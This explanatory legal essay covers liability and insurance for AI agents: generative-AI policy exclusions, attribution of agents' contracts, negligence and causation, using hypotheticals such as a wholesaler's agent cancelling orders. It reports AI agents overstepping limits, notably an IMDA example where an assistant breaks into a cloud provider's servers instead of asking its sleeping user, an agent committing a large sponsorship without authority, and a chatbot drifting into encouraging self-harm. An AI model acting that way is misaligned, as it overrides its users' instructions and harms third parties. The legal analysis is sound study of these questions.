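Until recently, a firm could hope that its ordinary liability policy covered AI because nothing in the policy excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and they now have standard wording to remove it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the analytics firm Verisk and unrelated to the standards body with the same initials, writes model policy language that many insurers use. It introduced three optional exclusions in January 2026:

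- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) from a general liability policy.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a policy for products and completed work.

Each exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US insurance agents' association Big I, ISO's definition covers a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". An agent built on a language model appears to fit this definition, even if its only harmful act was to cancel an order. If D's policy included CG 40 47, D's insurer would have a strong argument for refusing P's €820,000 claim. A general liability policy would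 not normally cover C's €180,000 loss anyway, because C suffered no injury or property damage.

It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo, a firm that sells specialist AI cover, predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but he had an interest in saying so. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but said some insurers might charge extra for the risk rather than lose customers. She also said there was no leading case yet on how courts would interpret the exclusions.

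The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes claims arising from the use of AI by any person or entity, and from a policyholder's own rules and procedures for AI. A director of D who faced a claim for approving the agent without proper checks might therefore have no cover under such a policy.

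Cyber insurance may not cover such a loss. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) explains that most cyber policies assume a specific security event, such as an employee's unauthorised access to data. D's agent used its own credentials to do what D allowed, so there was no such event. Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording to account for agents.

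### Policies written for AI

Specialist policies from Munich Re (aiSure), Armilla and AXA XL now cover risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than expected. Cover for poor performance would not obviously help D, whose agent achieved the 15% saving it was asked for.

A newer policy covers agents directly. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell will offer it to US businesses from 1 January 2027. It pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate or unsafe outputs, or failing to stay within established controls. It may cover the cost of investigating the incident, money the agent wrongly paid out, and charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop. It may also cover claims by outsiders, including for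 bodily injury caused by "an autonomous digital action".

That last item sounds like P's injury, but a US firm in D's position would first have to show that an AI Incident had happened. The agent stayed within its scope, needed no approval and obeyed every limit. The firm's best argument would be that a cancellation that left patients without medicine was an unsafe output. The insurer might answer that the agent handled the data correctly but the data was wrong. Before buying a policy, a firm should describe this kind of loss and ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it is covered.

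The firm should also ask about coverage limits, because neither Cowbell's launch report nor Big I's account of Testudo's policy gives any. A policy that covered bodily injury only up to €250,000, for example, would leave D to pay most of P's claim.

Testudo designed its policy for companies that use AI bought from others. It covers injuries from relying on AI outputs and financial losses that negligent errors cause outsiders, possibly including C's loss. D could be eligible, but S probably would not be, since Testudo excludes firms that customise models to build AI applications. The policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers only claims made while it is in force. If P sued three years after the injury and D had let the policy lapse, D might have no cover despite having been insured at the time of the injury.

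Insurers differ in what they ask of customers. Testudo promises to avoid invasive, time-consuming audits. Harbor is a start-up that raised $10 million in October. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen, and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Ten losses as large as the wholesaler's would cost more than Harbor raised, so a buyer should ask who else would pay claims.

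Cowbell's definition also suggests that a customer who wants to show that an agent exceeded its scope or skipped an approval must prove what the scope was and which approvals the agent needed. A control register and a good log would therefore help with an insurance claim as well as an investigation.

### Why loss without a malfunction is hard to insure

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often losses happen and how much they cost. If one deployer in 1,000 loses €1 million each year, the expected cost is €1,000 per deployer, and if one in 100 does, it is €10,000. Insurers have too few past losses from agents to tell these cases apart. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. But McMullin says most AI litigation has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, which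 reveal little about how often an agent that works as built will injure someone.

Losses may also arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a given year. The expected total cost is €10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. But if every firm uses the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then face 1,000 claims at once, totalling €1 billion. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

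The wholesaler's loss falls between these extremes. It depended on D's own data and instruction, which other customers would not share. But a new version of M's model that followed instructions more literally could expose different mistakes at many firms in the same week. An insurer could limit this risk by covering customers of several model developers, but that is harder when most firms buy from the same few.

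Lam argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some customers at all. An exclusion lets D keep its insurance for fires and falls, but D has to pay for the agent's harm with its own money. Unless the law makes insurance compulsory, D may run the agent without cover, and P could win the full €820,000 in court but receive only what D can afford.

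## Deciding whether a business is bound by what its agent did

Suppose D notices the shortage and asks a supplier to deliver an order that the agent cancelled. The supplier has sold the stock to someone else and replies that D cancelled the order. D says that none of its staff decided to cancel it. The outcome depends on whether the agent's act counts in law as D's own, which insurance does not settle.

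In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, called the principal, and both must agree to the arrangement. D's purchasing agent does not meet this definition, because software is not a legal person and cannot consent. Its acts can still bind D, because statutes on electronic contracting attribute a machine's output to whoever uses the machine, and courts can apply the rules on human agents by analogy.

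For an order, a cancellation or any other step in a contract, an investigator can ask five questions:

1. Who was using the system that carried out the act?
2. Had that person or firm allowed acts of this kind?
3. If not, had it given the other side reason to believe that it had?
4. Did it accept the act afterwards, knowing the facts?
5. Is there a reason to release it, such as a mistake the other side knew about?

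A deployer is normally bound by its agent's act if it allowed the act, appeared to allow it, or accepted it later, unless there is a reason to release the deployer.

### Connecting the act to a person

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. Under the Massachusetts version, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Act treats an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, so if a firm's computer orders goods when stock runs low, the order is the firm's, just as if a clerk had typed it. The drafters thought software might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

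The Act gives a deployer little help when its agent makes a mistake. Someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error. They must report the error promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. A deployer whose own agent makes the error has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

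The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it, but it deals more directly with AI and covers ending a contract as well as making one. A machine's act is attributed under whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have none, it is attributed to the person who used the system to perform the act, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) lists factors that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited from the act. At the wholesaler, all three factors point to D.

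Even if an agent's act is attributed to its user, an optional article of the model law prevents the other party from relying on it if the user could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The article applies even when the system operated as designed. It protects the user from a party who takes advantage of an obvious mistake, but not from one who had no reason to notice anything odd.

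### Authority and later acceptance

Actual authority comes from what the principal has told the agent it may do. For an AI agent, the evidence would be its instructions, settings and permissions. Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a certain kind of task may also have implicitly authorised the agent to do it.

Apparent authority comes from what the principal has led the other side to believe. The agent's own assurances are not enough, because otherwise any impostor could create authority by claiming to have it. But outsiders can reasonably rely on a business's decision to put an agent on its website or give it a company email address.

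A private limit on an agent's authority may not protect the firm that set it. Suppose D tells its agent not to place orders above €10,000, but the agent orders €20,000 of stock from D's purchasing address. A supplier that didn't know about the limit could probably hold D to the order. D would be safer if software blocked orders above the limit or if its suppliers knew about it.

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits. If D learned of the €20,000 order and then sold the stock, D could hardly refuse to pay for it.

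### The Davos sponsorship

Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to the 24,000-franc (about $31,000) sponsorship at Davos. Yao, relying on a *New York Times* report of March 2026, writes that the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

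Heyneman's request for a speaking slot or meetings allowed the agent to write to strangers and perhaps to agree on a time, but it is hard to read that request as permission to spend $31,000. It might have given the agent authority to spend money if he had included a budget for the trip.

The businessman's best argument would be apparent authority, which depends on what he saw. If the messages came from Heyneman's own account under Heyneman's name, the businessman had little reason to think anyone else was writing, and Heyneman had made that possible by giving the agent access. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI assistant, a careful seller would have asked a person to confirm the deal before counting on the money. The optional article in the UNCITRAL model law would lead to much the same inquiry, since its application depends on whether the businessman should have known that Heyneman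 did not expect the deal.

Heyneman seems unlikely to have ratified the agreement. He objected to the price, and paying a much smaller sum to attend does not mean he accepted the sponsorship. If he had taken a sponsor's place on the programme, he would have found it much harder to disown the agreement.

On these facts, the sponsorship probably did not bind him if the businessman knew he was dealing with software, but it may well have if the businessman did not know. The agent's instructions were the same in both cases. A user who wants to avoid such disputes should have the agent identify itself as software and state that it cannot commit money.

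### Tool use, joint planning and drift

An injured outsider has no contract to enforce, so rules about an agent's authority to make contracts don't help them. The closest rule for human workers makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The employer remains liable if a delivery driver makes a minor detour, such as stopping for coffee on the way, but usually isn't liable if the driver goes on a "frolic", such as taking the van to the seaside for the weekend. Someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.

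Yao adapts these rules to AI by distinguishing three kinds of interaction:

| Interaction | Who decides what | Yao's example | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person controls each step | A search query | Ordinary law on defective products and warnings |
| Joint planning | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent advises and the person acts | The Davos sponsorship; lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Independent contractors; professional negligence |
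| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the person's goal with another | A companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm | An employee's frolic |

In the Davos case, Yao would shift liability for the harmful means towards the firms that let the agent commit money without a spending cap or confirmation. In a case of drift, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design and the user not liable at all. The wholesaler's case is one of joint planning, because cancelling orders was a means to the saving D had asked for. That would not free D from liability, because D was the deployer as well as the user and had set the permissions itself.

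The comparison with independent contractors concerns injuries and other wrongs, whereas a contract made through an agent depends on the agent's authority. An auctioneer, for example, is usually independent of the seller but can still bind the seller to a sale. Yao's control test therefore cannot show whether Heyneman owed 24,000 francs.

The test could also reward careless delegation. A user who writes one vague instruction and leaves the agent unsupervised controls fewer of its methods than one who sets detailed limits, and so looks more like a contractor's client. Yao reduces this problem by counting a knowing grant of blanket authority against the user, but many users will not have thought about what they were granting.

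Drift is also not much like a frolic, in which an employee pursues a private purpose and can be sued for the damage. Software has no private purposes and no money to pay damages. An employer's liability normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong, but software has no legal duties to breach. Yao's proposal to make the developer liable may be good policy, but it needs a justification beyond the comparison with employees.

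Finally, the border between joint planning and drift is unclear. Yao looks for a chain of subgoals connecting the harmful step to the user's goal, but a broad enough goal connects to almost anything. In the attack on Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer, Yao treats the operator's original delegation as joint planning, writing the attack as closer to drift, and publishing it as joint planning again. Yao sees this step-by-step classification as a strength because a court can examine the particular step that caused the harm. But here the harm required both writing and publishing the attack, and the two categories would place liability differently.

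### Statements by a company's software

Courts have had less difficulty with software that gives people false information on a company's behalf. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that customers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *AI and Liability*, 2026). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

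The decision is well known but narrow. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. It awarded compensation for negligent misrepresentation, so it did not decide that a chatbot's promise creates a contract.

In May 2026, a German court, the Regional Court of Munich, went further and ordered Google to stop describing a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary as "known for dubious business practices". ThePHRASE had appeared in Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, for searches that included the word "scam", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Search engines had enjoyed some protection because they list other people's pages, but the court held that an AI overview is Google's own new content, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

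PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court also found that Google could have compared the summary with its sources and failed to do so even after the publishers complained. The court was not persuaded that users could check for themselves. The ruling is an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*), and Google told reporters in June that it would appeal. For now, the ruling is good evidence of how one court attributes AI statements, but it is not a settled rule of German law.

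Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise firms could replace writers, lawyers and doctors with software and escape liability for the same mistakes. This is a good reason to reject Air Canada's argument, but not to bind deployers to everything their AI agents do. A human agent's contract binds a company only if the agent had actual or apparent authority to make it, and the same limit should apply to software.

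### Whose knowledge counts when machines trade

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when no person took part in the transaction. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, so its software could not obtain outside market prices. As a result, B2C2's trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

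Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract if the other side knew of the mistake. B2C2 had traded through a program, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. He did not know of any mistake, so the trades stood. The minority judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen that the price resulted from a gross error.

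The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same input. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the ruling applies to AI agents, which may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated. If the programmer's knowledge decides the matter, a firm whose agent exploits an obvious pricing error could almost always keep the profit. The paper objects to the minority's test because traders could not be sure a deal would stand until a court had decided what was commercially reasonable.

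That uncertainty seems worth accepting for AI agents, at least when the error is enormous. An agent built on a language model might write that a price must be a mistake and then buy anyway. It would be strange for a court to ignore that record and ask only what a programmer knew months earlier.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v Workday*, the word "agent" has its older, legal sense. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, claims that screening software from the US company Workday discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. US discrimination laws apply to employers and their agents. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the federal court in California found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates.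 The court found no support for calling Workday an employment agency.

The agent in that theory is Workday, a company that can be sued. Frankfurt Kurnit obscures this by describing the software itself as the possible agent. The court allowed a claim against a vendor to which employers had delegated part of their work, but did not give the vendor's software any legal status.

In May 2025 the court in the Workday case gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and in June 2026 it refused to dismiss the claims, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. On 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge to break up that group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It also opposed wider classes that could include millions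 of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer switches on and configures the features. The court has let the applicants' theory go forward, but they have not yet proved discrimination or that Workday was in fact an agent.

The theory would be harder to use against S, because it relies on statutes that define employers to include their agents. D also wrote the instruction and ran the purchasing agent itself. Even if a court treated S as D's agent, claimants could sue S too, but that would not release D from liability.

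### Payments allowed in general but not in particular

Suppose a user saves a payment card with an agent and asks it to book a hotel in Lisbon for up to €400. The agent pays €380 for a non-refundable room an hour from the conference the user is attending. The user agreed to a hotel payment of about this size but would not have agreed to pay for this room.

The hotel received a valid booking, and the bank received the correct card details. Under EU payment law, a bank must normally refund a payment the customer did not authorise, but a customer can consent to a series of payments in advance. It is unclear whether a general instruction to an agent counts as consent to each payment the agent makes. In the United States, a consumer who gives another person access to a bank account generally cannot call that person's transfers unauthorised until the consumer has told the bank to stop them. That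 rule refers to a person, so lawyers can argue about whether it covers software.

Frankfurt Kurnit thinks the answer will depend on how much authority the consumer delegated, what the set-up led sellers to believe, and which confirmations the agent asked for. The firm also points out that if the agent clicked "accept" on the hotel's terms, the consumer may never have had notice of the no-refund rule. Whether a website must admit the agent is a separate question.

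Visa and OpenAI have announced a partnership to build agents that buy things for people. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the customer did not want, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa won't. OpenAI's terms, as the previous section showed, make users responsible for what their agents do.

It would help to separate payments that exceed the user's spending limit from poor choices within it. If the payment request included the limit, the bank could refuse a €600 booking that exceeded it, and it would be fair to make the bank bear the loss if it did not. The bank cannot tell that a €380 room is in the wrong place. The agent's provider is better able to prevent that mistake, for example by showing the user a non-refundable booking before paying for it. EU consumer law already solves some of these cases by letting shoppers return most online purchases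 within 14 days, but hotel bookings for fixed dates are an exception.

### The 40 cancellations

The wholesaler's case is easier than the Lisbon hotel case. D was using the agent, and every cancellation was within the permission D had given it. The agent had actual authority, so the supplier does not need to rely on appearances or on anything D did afterwards.

Authority concerns the act, and D had authorised cancellations, so it cannot object that it never authorised a shortage. If a human buyer with the same instructions had cancelled the same orders, D could not have disowned the cancellations because the buyer had chosen badly. D also cannot rely on the combined value of the cancellations, because it had set no limit on the total.

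A claim of mistake would probably fail too. D could reasonably have expected its agent to cancel orders, even though it did not expect the result. The suppliers received ordinary cancellations from a regular customer and had no reason to suspect an error. D would have a better argument against a supplier that knew it was D's only source of the medicine and that patients were waiting, but D could still reasonably have expected the agent to cancel orders. The majority and minority approaches in *Quoine* would lead to the same result, because neither a programmer nor a reasonable trader would have recognised the cancellations as mistakes.

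The cancellations therefore bind D as its own acts, whether or not D had a right to cancel. If a supply contract did not allow cancellation, D has broken it and may owe the supplier compensation. D also cannot excuse its failure to supply clinic C by blaming the agent.

D could have changed this result by agreement. IMDA's working group gives the example of a company that reviews its agents' purchases once a week and has a contractual right to reverse them within that week. D and its suppliers could also have agreed that a cancellation takes effect only after a named buyer confirms it. The UNCITRAL model law would give effect to that agreed procedure. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard clauses for automated dealings between businesses in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute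 has not yet adopted.

Even if D is bound to the suppliers, it may still claim against S for supplying an unsuitable agent. Patient P is not entitled to compensation just because D is bound. P can answer any suggestion that the agent acted on its own account, but still needs a legal ground, such as negligence or a defective product, to make D or another firm pay.

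## Proving that someone was negligent

Patient P has no contract with any of the firms, so P's most likely claim is in negligence. To succeed against a defendant such as D or S, P must prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant had to take reasonable care not to harm people in P's position.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have.
- Causation: with that care, P would probably have escaped injury.
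- Remoteness: the injury was of a type that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen.

When an agent works as built, the plaintiff can't point to a malfunction, which would be the easiest evidence of carelessness. But the lack of a malfunction isn't a defence, because negligence concerns what people did. A defendant's instruction can be careless even if the agent followed it perfectly.

Lawyers disagree about how well these old rules will work for AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out the position of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the July statement concludes that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new set of rules. The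 statement does not bind courts. In the United States, Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, but that experts say existing law may not cover rogue agents.

Courts have hardly tested either view. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that very few cases on AI liability have reached the courts, and no court appears to have decided a negligence claim over an AI agent's act by early December 2026.

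### Alice's assistant

IMDA's discussion paper of May 2026 gives the most detailed worked example. It reports the views of more than 20 lawyers and officials, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The hypothetical case resembles the Melbourne gym booking, which became public three months later.

Company Y supplies an AI personal assistant that can operate a web browser. Y's terms warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and they make users responsible for those actions. Alice gives the agent a link to a document that she stores with cloud provider Z and that contains her phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she hasn't already authorised.

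One day Alice asks the agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it breaks into Z's servers. The break-in causes more downtime, loses Z money and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent had recognised that it should consult Alice, but noted that she was asleep and that the class might fill up.

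Unlike the wholesaler's agent, this one acted against its user's instructions. The browser tool still worked as designed, since it clicked where the model directed it. The working group first asked what each actor controlled, then what each could reasonably have done.

| Actor | What it controlled | What it could reasonably have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal or harmful acts; disclose known gaps, such as how often it fails to ask for confirmation |
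| Tool provider | The browser tool's code and access rules | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful |
| Company Y | The agent's design, its tools and its approval features | Test whether the agent takes illegal or unsafe actions; add safeguards if it does; disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | Her instructions, monitoring and approvals | Tell the agent to ask first, which she did; watch it work |
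| Cloud provider Z | Its own security, but little about the agent | Take standard security measures, which the case assumes it did; perhaps keep agents out |
| Z's other customers | Where they stored their documents | Nothing more |

Members disagreed about how much to expect of model developers. Some would expect them to guard only against general risks, such as invented facts and leaked data, because nobody can anticipate every use of a general model. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and should do more to make it safe. The group also did not settle whether Z should guard against agents in particular, since that might depend on whether Z knew about or wanted their visits.

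Alice has the best defence. The paper suggests judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", who probably would not have to watch an agent constantly. To watch this one, she would almost certainly have had to stay up until midnight, when she could have booked the class herself.

### Duty to people the firm has never met

Members generally agreed that carelessness by any of these actors could foreseeably damage Z and its customers. They were less sure that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty of care. Y did not know who stored documents with Z, and a duty to all those customers would be almost a duty to the whole world.

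Y might owe a duty of care because it sells its agent for wide use and people expect it to keep fixing security flaws. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UKJT reached a related conclusion, that software updates could support a duty of care for an application developer. S would find it harder than Y to deny a duty, because it built a purchasing agent for a medicine wholesaler and could easily work out that patients depended on the stock.

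P's claim has a different difficulty. D failed to have a medicine on the shelf, rather than giving P something harmful, and courts are less willing to impose liability for failing to help than for making things worse. In *Moch v Rensselaer Water* (1928), a water company had failed to keep enough pressure in a city's hydrants, and a warehouse burned down. New York's highest court held that the company owed the warehouse's owner no duty.

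D would compare itself to the water company. P could reply that D cancelled orders that were already in place, and that C relied on D and would have bought elsewhere if it had known. EU law also requires medicine wholesalers to maintain continued supply within the limits of their responsibilities. These are good replies, but P can't take the duty for granted.

Clinic C would have more trouble than P. C suffered no injury and no damage to its property, so its €180,000 loss is purely financial. English and American courts usually refuse to compensate such losses in negligence. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), builders cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it could have melted while the power was off.

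One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread. If one medicine runs short, clinics, their insurers and the employers of patients who miss work may all lose money, and nobody could say in advance how many others would have claims. Bodily injuries are usually fewer and easier to identify.

The rule has exceptions, mainly where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as an adviser might. The law in some countries is also more favourable to claimants. Singapore's courts, for example, apply the same test of duty to every kind of loss, which would help Z and the victims of identity theft. C can sue D for breach of contract anyway, so the rule matters most if D cannot pay and C turns to S.

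### Breach and the cost of a precaution

D has to meet the standard of a careful medicine wholesaler, which is higher than Alice's. According to Whittaker's summary of the UKJT statement, careless users of AI and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. Developers of general-purpose models are mostly not liable for unforeseeable uses. D and S are therefore more likely to be liable than M.

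D might argue that few firms check their stock records before giving them to an agent. D could cite an essay in Noema, which describes AI developers as liable in negligence only if they omit well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. That may be how most cases will go, but courts do not have to accept an industry's habits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. An American court held the owners liable although most tugs carried no such radios, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

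The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later gave a test for deciding which precautions are sensible. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Hand reasoned that the owner should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a yearly check on critical medicines would cost D €5,000, and without it D has a 2% chance each year of causing the €1,000,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.02 × €1,000,000 = €20,000 a year. The check costs a quarter of that, so D should have done it. Negligence may not cover C's financial loss, but leaving that out only reduces the expected loss to €16,400, which is still more than the check costs.

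No check prevents every loss, so it is better to compare a check's cost with the expected loss it would remove. If the check caught only half of the dangerous entries, it would save €10,000 a year and still be worth making, but it wouldn't be worth making if it caught fewer than a quarter.

The result depends mostly on the 2% probability, which nobody can measure. If the yearly probability were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be only €1,000, and D would not be negligent under the formula. The break-even probability is 0.5%. Insurers have found that there are too few past losses from agents to tell such probabilities apart, so lawyers for each side could choose a figure that suits their case.

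Hindsight is also a problem. P's lawyers know which entry was wrong and can name the one check that would have found it. Before the loss, D might have had to consider 60 possible checks, which at €5,000 each would have cost €300,000 a year. D would still find it hard to explain why a medicine wholesaler left out this one.

The formula also treats a euro that D saves as equal to a euro of injury to P, although P never agreed to that trade-off. English courts weigh the same considerations without calculating, and American judges usually instruct juries to apply a "reasonable person" standard rather than an equation. The formula is most useful to a deployer before the agent runs, because a written estimate of the risk and the cost of a check shows that someone considered them.

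The formula also applies to S. Suppose S could make its agent compare recorded minimums with recent sales for €40,000 a year, and that 20 customers run the same risk as D. Their combined expected loss is €400,000, so S should add the comparison even though it costs eight times as much as D's check. But if every customer already made its own check, S's comparison would prevent far fewer losses. The formula doesn't determine which firm should act when either could, and a court may well find that both should have.

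### Causation when several things went wrong

The usual test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. P has to show only that it more likely than not wouldn't have. P seems able to show this against D, because anyone who compared the minimum of zero with recent sales would probably have noticed the mistake, and the agent followed the minimums it found.

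P would have a harder time if P's complaint was that S left out a confirmation step, because P would have to prove that D's buyer would probably have refused the cancellation. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused fewer than half of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, but about three-quarters when the prompt described the combined effect of the agent's steps. P's case against S may therefore depend on which kind of prompt a careful supplier would have built. Even so, averages from an experiment can't prove what one buyer would have done.

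D and S can both be liable, since a loss may have more than one cause. D's check would have saved P, and so would S's comparison. The but-for test works badly, however, if three suppliers each carelessly leak one detail about a customer and a thief needs any two of the details. Each supplier can truthfully claim that the theft would have happened without its leak. Under English law, a court may still accept that each careless party "materially contributed" to the damage, even though no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes this as one of the main additions to the final UKJT statement.

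A defendant may also argue that someone else's later decision broke the chain of causation. A knife manufacturer is not normally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal chose to commit it. The UKJT applies the same reasoning when someone misuses AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant failed to prevent misuse it should have stopped. If no such person intervened, the UKJT thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what the AI did autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. D could not argue that the agent's choice of which orders to cancel broke the chain, because D had set it to make that choice.

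Damages may fall if the claimant was also at fault. For example, Z would recover less if weak security had helped the agent break in.

### How people divide cause between humans and AI

Judges and jurors often rely on common sense to decide what caused a loss, which may favour a defendant who blames the agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested this in five online experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated how much the user and the AI each caused the loss, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

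In the first experiment, with 50 people, the AI's average score for causing the loss was 80 and the user's was 42. For blame, the AI scored 78 and the user 45. The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had decided. When the user ordered the hacking, the user's causal score rose to 82 and the AI's fell to 62. When the AI chose both the goal and the method, the scores were much the same as when it chose only the method.

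The third experiment swapped the roles. An AI told a human to make money, and the human decided to hack the banks. The human scored about 92 and the AI below 30. So people treated the choice of method as important in both cases, but judged a human more harshly than an AI that made the same choice.

Two more experiments, each with about 160 people, added other parties. One introduced a developer that had skipped security tests. Participants gave the developer about the same rating as the AI, and the user's rating fell while the AI's hardly changed. The other experiment split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The tool scored 78, the model 69 and the user 25, compared with 51 for the user of an undivided system.

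This last result could matter in court. D's lawyers might make D's role seem smaller just by describing the model, the forecasting tool and the ordering software one by one. P's lawyers should keep returning to the instruction and the stock list.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the wholesaler than about Alice. The story participants read involved an obvious crime, whereas D's agent made 40 permitted cancellations. Participants might distinguish less between D and an agent that stayed within its orders. Unlike jurors, they also heard no arguments or legal instructions and did not deliberate together.

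### The defence that California removed

California has barred one version of this argument, the defence that the AI caused the harm by acting on its own. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which a defendant had successfully argued that an AI was responsible for its own actions. It cited Air Canada's attempt to argue this about its chatbot. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI, even evidence that someone else was at fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain.

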